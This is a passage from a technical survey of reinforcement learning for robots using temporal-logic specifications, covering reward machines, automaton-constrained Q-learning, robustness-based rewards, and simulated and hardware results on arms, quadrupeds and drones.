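With γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, a robot that takes 500 steps to reach "finished" and then stays clear of the wall forever gets a return of 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.95. If the discount factor were 0.99 throughout, the return would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, and a slow success would score almost the same as a failure. A robot that scrapes the wall on its way gets a return of 0, however much time it saves. This corrects the fault in the simple docking reward, which favored the scraping route.

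The match isn't perfect for any fixed pair of factors. A robot that reaches "finished" after 500 steps, stays clear for 100 more and then hits the wall has violated the formula, yet its return is about 0.60. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as both factors approach 1, with γ approaching it much faster, a policy's expected return approaches the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

A reward machine is a more general version of the same idea, an automaton with rewards attached to its states or transitions. It can reward partial progress, for example by giving a small reward for entering "A done". Liu and colleagues cite a proof that reward machines can represent every co-safe formula, meaning a formula that a finite run can show to be satisfied. Rewarding partial progress speeds up learning but can change which policy is best. For example, a bonus for reaching A might favor a quick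 route to A that leaves the robot unable to reach B.

### Why the reward is sparse

Suppose a robot driving at random reaches A without touching the wall in one episode out of 50, and then gets from A to B in one out of 50 of those. Only one episode in 2,500 earns a reward. With a third place to visit at the same odds, it would be one in 125,000. All the other episodes return zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish those that reached A from those that didn't.

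Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, show how severe this problem can be on a small machine. They simulated a cart carrying a pole. The pole's tip must reach two heights in turn while the cart stays below a speed limit and repeatedly returns to a central zone. The automaton has three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition yields a reward. After 100 million steps, one standard algorithm had learned nothing useful in any of five training runs, and another had failed in one of five.

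The remedy is to replace each true-or-false label with a probability that rises smoothly with the margin, so that a near miss earns slightly more than a distant one. A differentiable simulator then calculates how a small change in an action would change the outcome, and the learner uses this to adjust its policy. The policies reached returns above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps, while the same algorithms did much worse with the ordinary labels. The method needs a simulator with usable derivatives, and all the experiments were simulated. The returns are a stand-in for satisfaction probabilities, not counts of successful runs.

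A simpler remedy, hindsight experience replay, makes use of failed episodes. Suppose the robot sets out for A but ends up at another spot, C. The episode still shows how to reach C, so the learner stores a copy relabelled with C as the goal, in which the final steps earn a reward. This works only if the policy receives the goal's position as an input. After training on many such copies, the robot can drive to most places in the room, including A.

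### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

A plain product gives the policy an automaton state such as "A done" but not the position of the next goal, so there is no goal to relabel. It also gives a collision the same zero reward as any other failure. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) addresses both problems by extracting more information from the automaton.

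Their program first finds the trap states, from which no path leads to an accepting state. For every other state, it collects the conditions on transitions into a trap and negates them, which gives the safety condition for that state. In our example, the condition is "not touching the wall" in "start", "A done" and "finished". The remaining outgoing transitions count as progress, and any places named in their conditions become subgoals. The subgoal is A in "start" and B in "A done". "Finished" keeps B as its subgoal so that the robot has somewhere to stay.

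Safety conditions can change between stages. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must avoid a region until it reaches either of two goals, and then go to a third. The automaton forbids the region only in its initial state, so the robot may cross the region later. The program uses the higher of two goals' estimated values when either goal is enough, and the lower when both are required.

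The method trains two neural networks. One estimates the return from each action, as in ordinary Q-learning. The other estimates the lowest safety margin the robot will encounter from then on, where the margin is the robustness of the current safety condition. For the four-second run in the robustness example, the correct estimate at the start is 0.05, the smallest wall margin. The policy considers only actions with a safety estimate above 0 and picks the one with the highest estimated return. If no action qualifies, it picks the one with the highest safety estimate.

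Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead adds up future costs and keeps the total below a limit. With a cost of 1 per collision and a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 10 steps ahead adds 0.90 to the total, and one 300 steps ahead adds 0.05. Someone has to choose a limit low enough to detect the distant collision but high enough to avoid false alarms from every small prediction error. The minimum margin is negative for both collisions, so a limit of 0 works for every task.

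The safety network learns from the rule

new estimate = γ_c × min(margin now, estimate for the next state) + (1 − γ_c) × margin now.

Suppose the robot is 0.40 clear of the wall but its next state has an estimate of −0.05, which means the robot will hit the wall. With γ_c = 0.80, the new estimate is 0.04, and the policy may take the action that leads to the crash. With γ_c = 0.98, the new estimate is −0.04, which rules the action out. Training starts with γ_c at 0.80 and raises it in stages to 0.98.

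Manganaris and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge to the correct values if there are finitely many states and actions and γ_c goes to 1. The proof doesn't cover the policies they trained, because their experiments used continuous positions and neural networks, and they found that they had to cap γ_c slightly below 1 for accurate learning. The constraint also applies to an average, which matters for any robot with noisy motion. If an action leads to a minimum margin of 0.5 in 90% of cases and −0.5 in the other 10%, its average is 0.4 and the policy may take it, even though one run in ten ends in a collision.

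### Results in simulation and on a UR5e arm

The experiments used three simulated robots: a point moving in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "Ant" with eight joints. Separately trained policies controlled the Ant's walking, and the new method only chose which of four directions to walk in. The obstacles were regions named in the formula, with no physical walls, so a robot could learn to avoid them only from the safety signal.

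Manganaris and colleagues trained with five random seeds for each robot and task, using 5 million interactions per seed, and tested every final policy in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps. The table gives the mean percentage of successful episodes and the standard deviation across seeds. The last column gives the range of means across the three robots for the Logical Options Framework, an older method that trains a separate policy for each subgoal and penalizes unsafe steps.

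| Task | Point | Quadcopter | Ant | Logical Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A, then B | 83.8 ± 26.4 | 100 ± 0 | 98.8 ± 2.8 | 91–99 |
| Reach A and B in any order | 98.8 ± 2.8 | 92.5 ± 16.8 | 98.8 ± 2.8 | 76–100 |
| Reach A, always avoid a region | 100 ± 0 | 95.0 ± 11.2 | 85.0 ± 3.4 | 0–15 |
| Avoid a region until A, then reach B | 60.0 ± 54.8 | 97.5 ± 3.4 | 87.5 ± 10.8 | 0 |
| Alternate between A and B, always avoid a region | 62.5 ± 41.8 | 82.5 ± 35.0 | 77.5 ± 12.9 | 0 |

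When there is nothing to avoid, the older method does better than the new one with the point robot, about as well with the quadcopter and worse with the Ant. The new method has the advantage when there is a forbidden region, because the older method's penalties almost never produce a policy that stays out of it. The third method in the comparison, a reward machine with extra rewards for progress, fails in nearly every case. For the alternating task, one complete round without entering the region counted as success.

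With five seeds, a result of 60.0 ± 54.8 is only possible if three policies succeeded in every episode and two in none. A single training run would therefore have produced either a perfect controller or a useless one. Oddly, this happened with the simplest of the three robots.

The method performed much worse when either of two parts was removed or replaced. Without relabelling, the success rate across all tasks except the alternating one fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. On tasks with a region to avoid, it fell from 75.4% to 4.6% when the safety network predicted summed costs instead of the minimum margin, even with the best of four cost limits. The 75.4% is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same kind of task averages 87.5% excluding the alternating task, but the drop is very large with either figure.

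The researchers also trained a policy for a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, to visit three points in a storage cabinet in order without entering the cabinet's walls or the table. The policy moved the tip of the arm in one of six directions at each step. It succeeded in all 16 simulated rollouts, though 16 are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. The team reports that the same policy also succeeded on a real arm in a real cabinet.

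The simulated cabinet had exactly the same geometry as the real one so that actions based on the simulation's state would be feasible on the real arm. This suggests that the arm relied on the simulated geometry and did not have to sense the cabinet. Manganaris and colleagues don't report the number of hardware runs, a success rate or any measured clearances. The test shows that the learned motions are physically possible, but it provides little evidence of how the policy would cope with a cabinet a few centimetres out of place. The team lists such mismatches as future work.

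The method also needs a deterministic automaton of the kind described above, which rules out formulas such as "eventually stay at the charger forever". It plans only for the current subgoals, so if the robot can visit either of two places first, it tends to choose the easier one, even if that makes the next leg much longer.

### Other work with robots

Robots were performing automaton-based tasks several years earlier. In *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) addressed the worry that learning agents exploit faulty rewards. In their best-known demonstration, robots prepared and served a hot dog. According to Boston University's *Robot Reinforcement*, the team trained the robots in a simulation with a safe region they were not to leave and a region for serving the food.

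An automaton can also track much faster events. In a trot, diagonal pairs of feet land alternately, so an automaton that records which pair landed last can reward the correct next contact. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies using Logical Rules* (2021) applies this kind of rule to four-legged robots.

Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid training from scratch for every new formula. Their program divides trained policies into skills and labels each with the automaton transition it causes and the condition it maintains on the way. For a new formula, the program builds the automaton, deletes every transition that no skill can make safely, and looks for a path through the rest. Suppose a robot in a Minecraft-like grid has learned to fetch an axe and to fetch wood, and must now fetch wood but not before the axe. With the axe skill, the robot may pass through the wood and collect it too early,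 so the program does not start the task. After training on 50 formulas, the program completed over 90% of 500 new ones and never broke a constraint. Moves in this grid always have the intended effect, which makes this result easier to achieve than with a physical robot.

The team then used the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in a mock household of 25 grid cells. The robot learned skills from two training tasks, such as taking a book to a desk, and had to combine them for ten new tasks. Eight were feasible deliveries of a book and juice in various orders, and the program was expected to refuse the other two. Liu and colleagues report that the robot behaved as expected, but they don't say how many attempts it made. Spot's own software handled the walking and arm movements, and the learned skills only determined where to go next and when to pick up or put down an object.

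*Mission-driven Exploration for Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Task Specifications* (Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tackles sparse rewards by making exploration less random. The program counts how many transitions separate the current automaton state from an accepting one, picks a neighbouring state that is one transition closer, and chooses a location that would trigger that transition. A separately trained network then suggests an action that leads there. At first, half of the exploratory actions follow these suggestions and half are random, but the program gradually stops using the suggestions as training continues.

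The simulated robot had two driven wheels and noisy motion, and the learning algorithm was not given its dynamics. The table gives the percentage of 120 starting positions from which the final policy succeeded, in rooms used for training and in new ones.

| Task | Training rooms | New rooms | Best rival, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three places, 10–12 obstacles | 72.5 | 63 | about 0 |
| Visit four places, one before another | 70.8 | 62.5 | 22.5 |
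| As above, but revisit two places forever | 88.3 | 42.5 | 0 |

In an easier room with three to five obstacles, a standard algorithm without guided exploration did better. Training the suggestion network also requires a map of each training room and trying actions from arbitrary positions, which is easy in a simulator but difficult with a real robot. The only hardware evidence is demonstration videos, without measurements.

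### Policies for formulas they were not trained on

Automaton Constrained Q-Learning must be retrained for each new formula. Other methods give the policy a description of the formula as an input, so that it might handle new ones. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods in simulation, with five seeds and 100 runs per seed. The table gives success rates first on formulas like those in training, then on unfamiliar ones.

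| Method | What describes the task to the policy | Letter grid | Simple planar robot, coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the whole remaining formula | 59 / 1 | 58 / 4 | 37 / 0 |
| RAD-embeddings | the automaton | 91 / 79 | 92 / 69 | 96 / 75 |
| GCRL-LTL | subgoals from a search of the automaton | 76 / 66 | 85 / 63 | 90 / 82 |
| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 83 / 70 | 84 / 71 | 98 / 95 |
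| GenZ-LTL | only the current subgoal | 98 / 94 | 98 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

Policies handle new formulas better when they have to interpret less of the formula. A policy given only "reach blue, avoid green" has trained on that instruction many times, even if the full formula is new. The unfamiliar formulas were also longer, so the drop in performance reflects length as well as novelty. Some failures were timeouts. In the coloured zones, RAD-embeddings broke a rule in 15% of the runs with unfamiliar formulas and ran out of time in about 16%.

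Staying safe was harder in open-ended tasks, such as endlessly revisiting two zones while avoiding two others. In the coloured zones, GCRL-LTL broke a rule in 46% of runs and DeepLTL in 34%, compared with 4% for GenZ-LTL. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to GenZ-LTL's explicit handling of safety constraints. The results of removing the minimum-margin network from Automaton Constrained Q-Learning are consistent with this explanation. The same laboratory developed both GenZ-LTL and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be useful.

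Success rates fell and violations rose when the team replaced the simple robot with a car or a legged robot, replaced laser distance readings with camera images, or let the zones move. These changes all make the test more realistic, so real hardware would probably do worse than the table shows.

### What no amount of planned data can guarantee

The convergence proofs above assume that training goes on forever. An engineer would prefer a guarantee of the form "after this many samples, the policy is within 1% of the best possible, with 95% confidence". For LTL formulas without a time limit, no algorithm can offer this in general when the transition probabilities are unknown. The parked robot that might slip into a wall illustrated the problem for safety requirements, and liveness requirements have it too.

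Suppose a robot must eventually reach a charger behind an automatic door. It can keep pressing the door's button, or it can take a ramp that gets it there half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. In one building, each press opens the door with probability 1 in 10,000, so a robot that keeps pressing will certainly get through eventually. In another, the button is dead. The best policy is to keep pressing until the door opens in the first building and to take the ramp in the second. Yet about 90% of the time, 1,000 presses in the first building all fail, and the robot then has the same data it would have collected in the second. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every building, because the door may open too rarely for the data to show it.

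Researchers have three ways around this limit, each with a cost.

A deadline removes the problem, because the learner can then safely ignore anything too rare to appear in its data. If the robot must arrive within 600 steps, for example, a door that opens once in a million presses raises its chance of success by at most 0.06 percentage points. STL requirements with bounded time windows have such a deadline. Restricting the formulas to co-safe ones, as Liu and colleagues do, isn't enough, because the only requirement in the door example, "eventually at the charger", is co-safe.

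Discounting also makes finite guarantees possible, but it changes the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the working button has a value of only about 0.01 and taking the ramp about 0.5, so the best discounted policy takes the ramp in both buildings. In the scheme of Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, pressing the button becomes better than taking the ramp only when γ exceeds roughly 0.9999. A high enough γ always exists, but choosing it requires knowing how rarely the door opens, which the learner doesn't know.

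The remaining option is to assume more about the machine. If an engineer knows that a working button opens the door at least once in 10,000 presses on average, 50,000 failed presses are strong evidence that the button is broken, because a working one would fail that many times in a row less than 1% of the time. Bozkurt and colleagues note that several earlier methods provide finite-sample bounds by learning a model of the transitions. Those methods must store every transition probability, so they are limited to small problems.

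Experiments in this area impose a deadline whether or not the formula has one. Manganaris and colleagues stop each test after 1,000 steps. Wang, Hasanbeig and colleagues stop after 500 steps and count two visits to an accepting state as success, even for a task that is supposed to continue forever. Their satisfaction rates therefore apply to time-limited versions of the formulas, which can be tested with finite data.

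## Training on how well a requirement is met

A reward based on an automaton depends on the stage the robot has reached, so a near miss and a wide miss earn the same reward. Robustness distinguishes them because it measures how well a requirement is met or how badly it is violated. A learner can use robustness directly as its reward, and the deadlines in a signal temporal logic (STL) requirement then stay in units of real time.

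### A robot arm and a toaster

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016; conference version 2017), Li, Vasile and Belta ran an early test of this idea on a real machine. They trained one arm of a Baxter robot to put a slice of bread in a toaster. The formula required the hand to avoid the table and the toaster at all times and eventually reach the slot. The gripper had to stay closed until the hand reached the slot and stay open from the next step on.

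They wrote it in a variant of temporal logic that scores measured quantities, as STL does, but makes time windows optional. They chose it because a designer who must give every subtask a deadline may set one that the robot's motors can't meet, even when the task's duration doesn't matter.

The arm learned on the real robot in 80 rounds of 10 attempts. Each attempt lasted about six seconds, for a total of roughly 80 minutes of movement. The team removed the toaster during training, so the arm could pass through the space where the toaster would stand. It lost more robustness the deeper it went into that space. For comparison, the team trained a second policy with a hand-made reward, a weighted sum of the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper's error.

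The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 test trials, while the one trained on a hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The hand-made reward might also have done better with other weights, which the team could not search exhaustively on a physical robot.

Li and colleagues attribute this result to the minimum in the robustness calculation. At any moment the score depends only on the worst part of the task, so the learner works on that part. The same property causes masking, and it helps only if the parts have comparable scales. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, while distances were in metres. Without rescaling, if the gripper was 40 units from open and the hand was 0.3 m from the slot, the score would reflect only the gripper, so the team normalized the gripper's margin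 manually.

### Smoothing the minimum

The racing car entering a bend had margins of −0.5 for lap progress, −0.45 for steering and −0.4 for minimum speed, and the minimum masked any improvement in steering. A soft minimum is a weighted average in which smaller margins get more weight:

softmin(z₁, …, z_K) = π₁z₁ + … + π_K z_K, with π_k = e^(−βz_k) / (e^(−βz₁) + … + e^(−βz_K)).

β controls how well the soft minimum approximates the true minimum. With β = 10, the three weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the soft minimum is −0.466. Raising β to 50 gives −0.496, which is close to the true minimum. Another common formula for the soft minimum is log-sum-exp, −(1/β) ln(e^(−βz₁) + … + e^(−βz_K)). The table shows how each score changes as the car corrects its steering, with β = 10.

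| Score | Steering margin −0.45 | −0.40 | 0.10 (fully straight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Weighted average | −0.466 | −0.458 | −0.472 |
| Log-sum-exp | −0.568 | −0.555 | −0.532 |

Both soft versions give the learner some credit for a small correction, which makes it easier to find improvements by trial and error. But the weighted average scores the full correction worse than no correction, because once the steering is fine, its margin gets almost no weight and the average falls back towards the two bad margins. Log-sum-exp avoids this problem because it always rises when any margin rises.

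Smoothing can also change the sign of the score. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, give error bounds for the log-sum-exp approximation of the minimum. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum and falls below it by at most ln(n)/β for n numbers. A positive score therefore guarantees that the requirement is met, but the requirement may still be met when the score is negative. For example, with β = 10, thirty readings that all clear the limit by 0.2 would score −0.14.

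The weighted average errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the minimum. Margins of −0.02, 0.10 and 0.20 give a positive score of 0.023, although the negative margin means the trajectory breaks a requirement. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) warns of this kind of error. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) avoids it by using log-sum-exp for minimums and a weighted average for maximums. Both approximations are underestimates, so a positive score means the trajectory meets the requirements.

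*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) proves that no score for "and" can have the right sign, equal the margins when they are all the same, and be smooth everywhere. Suppose there are two margins, both 0. Raising only one must leave the score at 0, because the other requirement is still on the edge of failure. If a smooth score doesn't change when either margin rises alone, it can't rise as fast as the margins when both rise together. But the second property requires it to, since two margins of 0.01 should score 0.01.

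*STLCG++* (2025) describes a common compromise of starting training with a smooth approximation and sharpening it towards the end. Smooth derivatives matter most for methods that differentiate robustness through a simulator, as one study did for a drone. Many standard reinforcement learning algorithms never differentiate the reward, so they benefit from the partial credit instead. Studies should evaluate the finished policy with the exact minimum, whichever score they use for training.

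### Whole episodes and sliding windows

Baxter's learner received one score for about 100 actions, so it had to compare many attempts to discover that the gripper had opened too early. Assigning credit to individual actions gets harder as the task gets longer, and computing the score earlier doesn't solve the problem. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) points out that for a formula spanning a whole episode, the robustness partway through is a poor guide to the final result.

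The alternative is to score a short formula at every step over a sliding window of recent readings. This gives feedback quickly but can assign it to the wrong action. For example, if the formula requires a robot to have stayed upright for the last 30 steps and the robot stumbles, the score stays negative for 30 steps after the robot recovers, so good actions receive bad rewards.

As with "first A, then B", the policy needs memory, this time of when it last visited each place. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) gives the example of a point on a line that must visit the region from −2.5 to 0 and the region from 0 to 2.5 at least once in every three steps. If the point is now at 1.5 and its previous three positions were −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, it must return to the left region immediately. If they were −1.5,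 −2.5 and −0.5, it can stay where it is for now.

Giving the policy its stored history works for short windows, but a grid with 36 cells has about 60 million sequences of five positions, though many may be physically impossible. Venkataraman and colleagues replaced the history with a countdown for each subtask, which resets when the robot visits the required region and otherwise decreases by one at each step.

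Using countdowns instead of stored history left 900 states for a patrol between two regions with a five-position window. Training took 18 minutes, compared with 290 minutes using stored history. With a six-position window, the countdown version took 24 minutes and the stored-history version ran out of memory. The final policies satisfied the patrol formula in 68% to 84% of 500 simulated runs, with the lowest rate for the tightest deadline. Countdowns work only for formulas with limited nesting of temporal operators.

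### Gaits for a four-legged robot

A gait repeats in well under a second, so a short window can contain the whole pattern. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* to train a single policy for a simulated Barkour, a four-legged Google robot with 12 motorized joints.

The intended gait depended on the commanded speed. Up to 0.7 m/s, the robot was to use a walking trot, in which diagonal legs move together and three or more feet are regularly on the ground. From 0.7 to 1.7 m/s, it was to trot, usually with two feet down. Above 1.7 m/s, it was to bound, landing on the front pair of feet and then the hind pair, with moments in the air. The team derived these boundaries from the Froude number, v²/(gh), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is leg length. The Froude number predicts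 when four-legged animals and robots of different sizes change gait.

The reward at each step came from the last 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds, which is roughly one cycle of slow walking. Three of the formulas, with W for this window, were:

- Speed, in every gait: always over W, |forward speed − commanded speed| ≤ ε.
- Walking trot: always over W, eventually[0,K] (at least three feet on the ground), where K is a number of steps.
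- Bound: eventually over W the front pair lands, and eventually over W the hind pair lands.

Other formulas limited the body's tilt and height, the motor torques, and the fraction of time that particular feet were on the ground.

#### Fitting the thresholds and adding up the reward

The motors' specification gave the torque limit of 18 Nm. To set most other thresholds, Atasever and colleagues collected 50 expert trajectories for each of the three speed ranges. The experts were policies trained separately for each range by the team. Each trajectory lasted 10 seconds, and the team discarded the first two seconds.

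They then set the thresholds at quantiles of the recorded values, for example the 99th percentile for errors and a low percentile for minimum values. If an expert's speed error were below 0.25 m/s in 99% of the readings, ε would be 0.25. This keeps a single stumble from setting the limit. But the thresholds describe what the experts did, which isn't necessarily what a user needs. A clumsy expert would also produce lenient limits.

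The reward combines three groups of margins, each reduced to one number by the weighted-average soft minimum:

r = w₁ tanh(safety) + w₂ tanh(tracking) + w₃ tanh(gait) − w₄ × effort.

The tanh function limits each number to between −1 and 1, so a huge margin in one group can't dominate the total. Effort is the sum of squared motor torques, averaged over the window. Because the groups are added together, an improvement in speed raises the reward even when the gait is poor. Adding them also means that good speed tracking can make up for a poor gait, and that safety doesn't have the strict priority it had in the racing car's reward.

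Training took 400 million control steps, equivalent to about 93 days of movement, spread over 8,192 parallel simulations. The simulator varied the friction and the motor response.

#### Right speed, wrong gait

The team tested the policy in 20 rollouts at each of nine speeds and compared it with four others. The first used formulas that GPT-5.5 wrote, with the same threshold fitting and training. The second switched between the three experts according to the commanded speed. The third used the hand-tuned reward from the original Barkour paper, and the fourth, Text2Reward, used reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote directly. A rollout counted as successful if its average forward speed was within 15% of the commanded speed. The table gives the percentage of successful rollouts.

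| Commanded speed (m/s) | Hand-written formulas | GPT-written formulas | Switching experts | Hand-tuned reward | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.6 (six speeds) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most useful finding, which doesn't appear in these numbers, is that only the hand-written formulas produced the intended gait at every speed. An evaluation based on speed alone would have missed this. The hand-tuned policy succeeded every time at 1.9 m/s but did not bound, and Text2Reward succeeded every time at 1.3 and 1.6 m/s but used the wrong gait.

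The evidence about gait is weaker than the evidence about speed, because the team judged gaits by watching videos. The paper doesn't report how often the gait formulas were satisfied, although this would have been easy to compute because the simulator provides every foot contact and the formulas already define each gait in numbers.

The comparison at high speed also needs care. The switching policy's failures above 1.8 m/s are unsurprising, because the bounding expert's trajectories covered only 1.5 to 1.8 m/s; the team couldn't get reliable ones at higher speeds. The hand-written formulas did carry over to speeds beyond the experts' range, including slightly beyond the 1.9 m/s limit used in training. However, 20 successes out of 20 at one speed are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

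The intended gait was not always efficient. At 0.3 m/s, the new policy used more than twice as much energy per metre as the expert. Atasever and colleagues warn that short distances inflate this measure at low speeds, but the inflation affects both policies. At 1.6 m/s, the new policy used about a quarter less energy than the expert.

The GPT-written formulas worked for walking and most trotting, but the gait began to drift near the top of the trotting range. At higher speeds, the robot stayed upright but did not reach the commanded speed. Since the rest of the process was the same, the most likely cause is something missing or wrong in the formulas. The gap is specific to GPT-5.5 and is little evidence about newer models.

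#### Window length and changes of gait

With hand-written formulas, windows of 10 steps or more reliably produced the intended gait. Windows of one and five steps did not, although their speed success rates were 100% and 99.4%. This is partly because the formula for a bound requires both pairs of feet to land within the window, which is nearly impossible in 0.02 seconds. Longer windows were not always better. The 10-step window had a 100% success rate at every speed, including 2.1 m/s, where the 30-step policy in the main comparison had a 70% rate.

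Changing gait during a run was much harder than keeping the same gait. The team tested several pairs of speeds, changing the commanded speed partway through each run. The table gives the range of success rates across those pairs, in percent.

| Change of gait | 10-step window | 20-step window | 30-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to trot, or trot to walk | 100 | 100 | 95–100 |
| Trot to bound | 50–90 | 0–30 | 0–35 |
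| Bound to trot | 0–10 | 85–100 | 20–55 |

None of the windows worked well for switching both from trotting to bounding and back. With 10 steps, the robot could often speed up into a bound but almost never slow down again. With 20 steps, it was the other way around. The policy received only the last 15 steps of sensor readings, while the 20- and 30-step rewards also depended on earlier ones, which may have contributed to the problem. Atasever and colleagues suggest adapting the window to the transition.

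The policy had been trained on flat ground and chose its gait without regard to terrain. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials down a 5° slope, 9 of 20 up one, 11 of 20 down shallow stairs and 4 of 20 up them. All of this was in simulation, so the results don't show how a real Barkour robot would move.

### Choosing the times in advance

Longer tasks don't fit into a short window. Suppose a robot must visit A and B within 160 steps, in either order. The formula sets no time for either visit, so the learner has no immediate target. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) first assigns a time to each visit, for example step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The policy takes this schedule as input, along with a clock and a record of its progress. At each step, its reward depends on the distance to the current subgoal, with bonuses for reaching subgoals and penalties for entering forbidden regions.

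The program searches for the times during training by trying random schedules, schedules that have worked before, and schedules to which the learner assigns a high estimated value. For a simulated four-legged "Ant" with the task above and an obstacle to avoid, the estimated value was low for schedules that allowed fewer than 40 steps to reach the first region or put the two visits too close together. The remaining promising schedules formed two groups, one for each order of visits.

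Meng and colleagues tested this method on five simulated systems, with 10 formulas per system, seven training runs per formula and 512 starting states. For a point moving in a plane, its success rate was 87.5%, slightly above the 84.1% for a method that stores history. It succeeded 86.5% of the time on a quadcopter and 61.6% on the Ant, where most other methods stayed below 10%. The comparison favored the other methods, because each had 10 attempts per starting state and only the best attempt counted.

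To find out which parts of the reward mattered, the team retrained the policy for the moving point with some of them removed.

| Reward | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Robustness only | 12 |
| Robustness and penalties | 47 |
| Robustness, penalties and subgoal bonuses | 50 |
| Robustness, penalties and distance to subgoal | 85 |
| All terms | 89 |

The policy had its clock and progress record in all five cases, so poor memory can't explain the first result. Robustness alone was too sparse a signal for these tasks, even on the simplest system. Removing the progress record also lowered the success rate, from 85% to 48% with the reward in the fourth row, and removing the clock as well lowered it to 11%.

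The method does not handle "or" or requirements such as "always eventually recharge", and the team tested it with at most five times to choose. It is also not guaranteed to find the best policy.

The tube method of Jagabathula and colleagues fixes both the route and the timing before training. For a round tube, the reward at each step is the tube's radius minus the robot's distance from the tube's centre, multiplied by a constant. For a box-shaped tube, the reward is a weighted sum of the margins in each direction. With equal weights, a robot outside the tube would get a positive reward if its margin were 0.5 in one direction and −0.3 in the other.

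### Adding clocks to an automaton

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) returns to automata and adds clocks to them. Under the rule "after visiting a target, return to the centre within 30 steps", each visit creates an obligation with its own clock. Returning before the clock reaches 30 meets the obligation, and returning later counts as a failure. The policy's input includes the running clocks and the automaton's states.

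The automaton can also use graded labels, like those in the LTL experiments with a differentiable simulator, so a robot exactly on a region's boundary counts as half inside. The learner earns rewards for accepting states, as with the LTL automata, but it also earns more by keeping a safe distance from boundaries. Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with the maximum possible return satisfies the formula with probability 1.

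They tested the method on five simulated machines, ranging from a pole on a cart to a robotic hand. A position signal had to go above 3 and later below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version added the 30-step rule. The comparison policies received STL robustness as a reward at every step. Some had the last 5, 50 or 500 readings as memory, and others used a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember.

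On the easier task, the new method quickly reached 100% satisfaction, and the other methods were competitive on only one machine. Under the 30-step rule, the other methods did much worse, while the new method still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. A version with plain true-or-false transitions had similar satisfaction rates but smaller margins. This suggests that the structured memory and rewards accounted for most of the success, and that the graded transitions mainly increased the margins. None of the other methods combined a robustness reward with the clocks, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from memory alone.

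Each outstanding deadline may need its own clock, and the memory can hold only a limited number of clocks, set at 50 in the experiments. When the memory is full, the program discards any new obligation and the learner permanently loses the reward attached to it.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues combine the two approaches more loosely, using short STL formulas to trigger an automaton's transitions. In one test, a cart balancing a pole had to visit A on the left, then go to B on the right and stay there. It earned 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step at B. Under some policies, the cart stayed on the left, collecting 2 points per step, and never went to B. The team added a formula that detects this, eventually[100,200] always[0,300] (position < 0), and ended the episode whenever it became true. All 10 training runs with this rule reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the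 10 runs without it stalled at about 800.

### When each approach fits

Robustness works well for requirements on continuous quantities that can be checked over a short time window. For a legged robot, small changes in speed, tilt or foot timing immediately change the score, so the learner gets feedback at every step. An ordinary automaton can enforce the order of footfalls, as in earlier work on four-legged robots, but it treats a speed error just over the limit the same as a fall.

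An automaton suits long tasks with several stages better than robustness does, because it keeps a compact record of progress. Its reward also doesn't depend on whether distance is measured in metres or centimetres. However, its feedback is sparse, and it needs clocks to handle deadlines. With robustness, the engineer must choose scales, a sharpness and a window length, and the Barkour results show that the window length alone can determine whether a robot can slow down from a bound. Masking also remains a problem wherever a minimum combines unrelated requirements.

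The evidence doesn't show which approach is better for gaits. The Barkour study didn't compare its method with an automaton-based policy, so a simple rule about footfalls combined with an ordinary speed reward might have done as well.

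## Blocking actions that would break a rule

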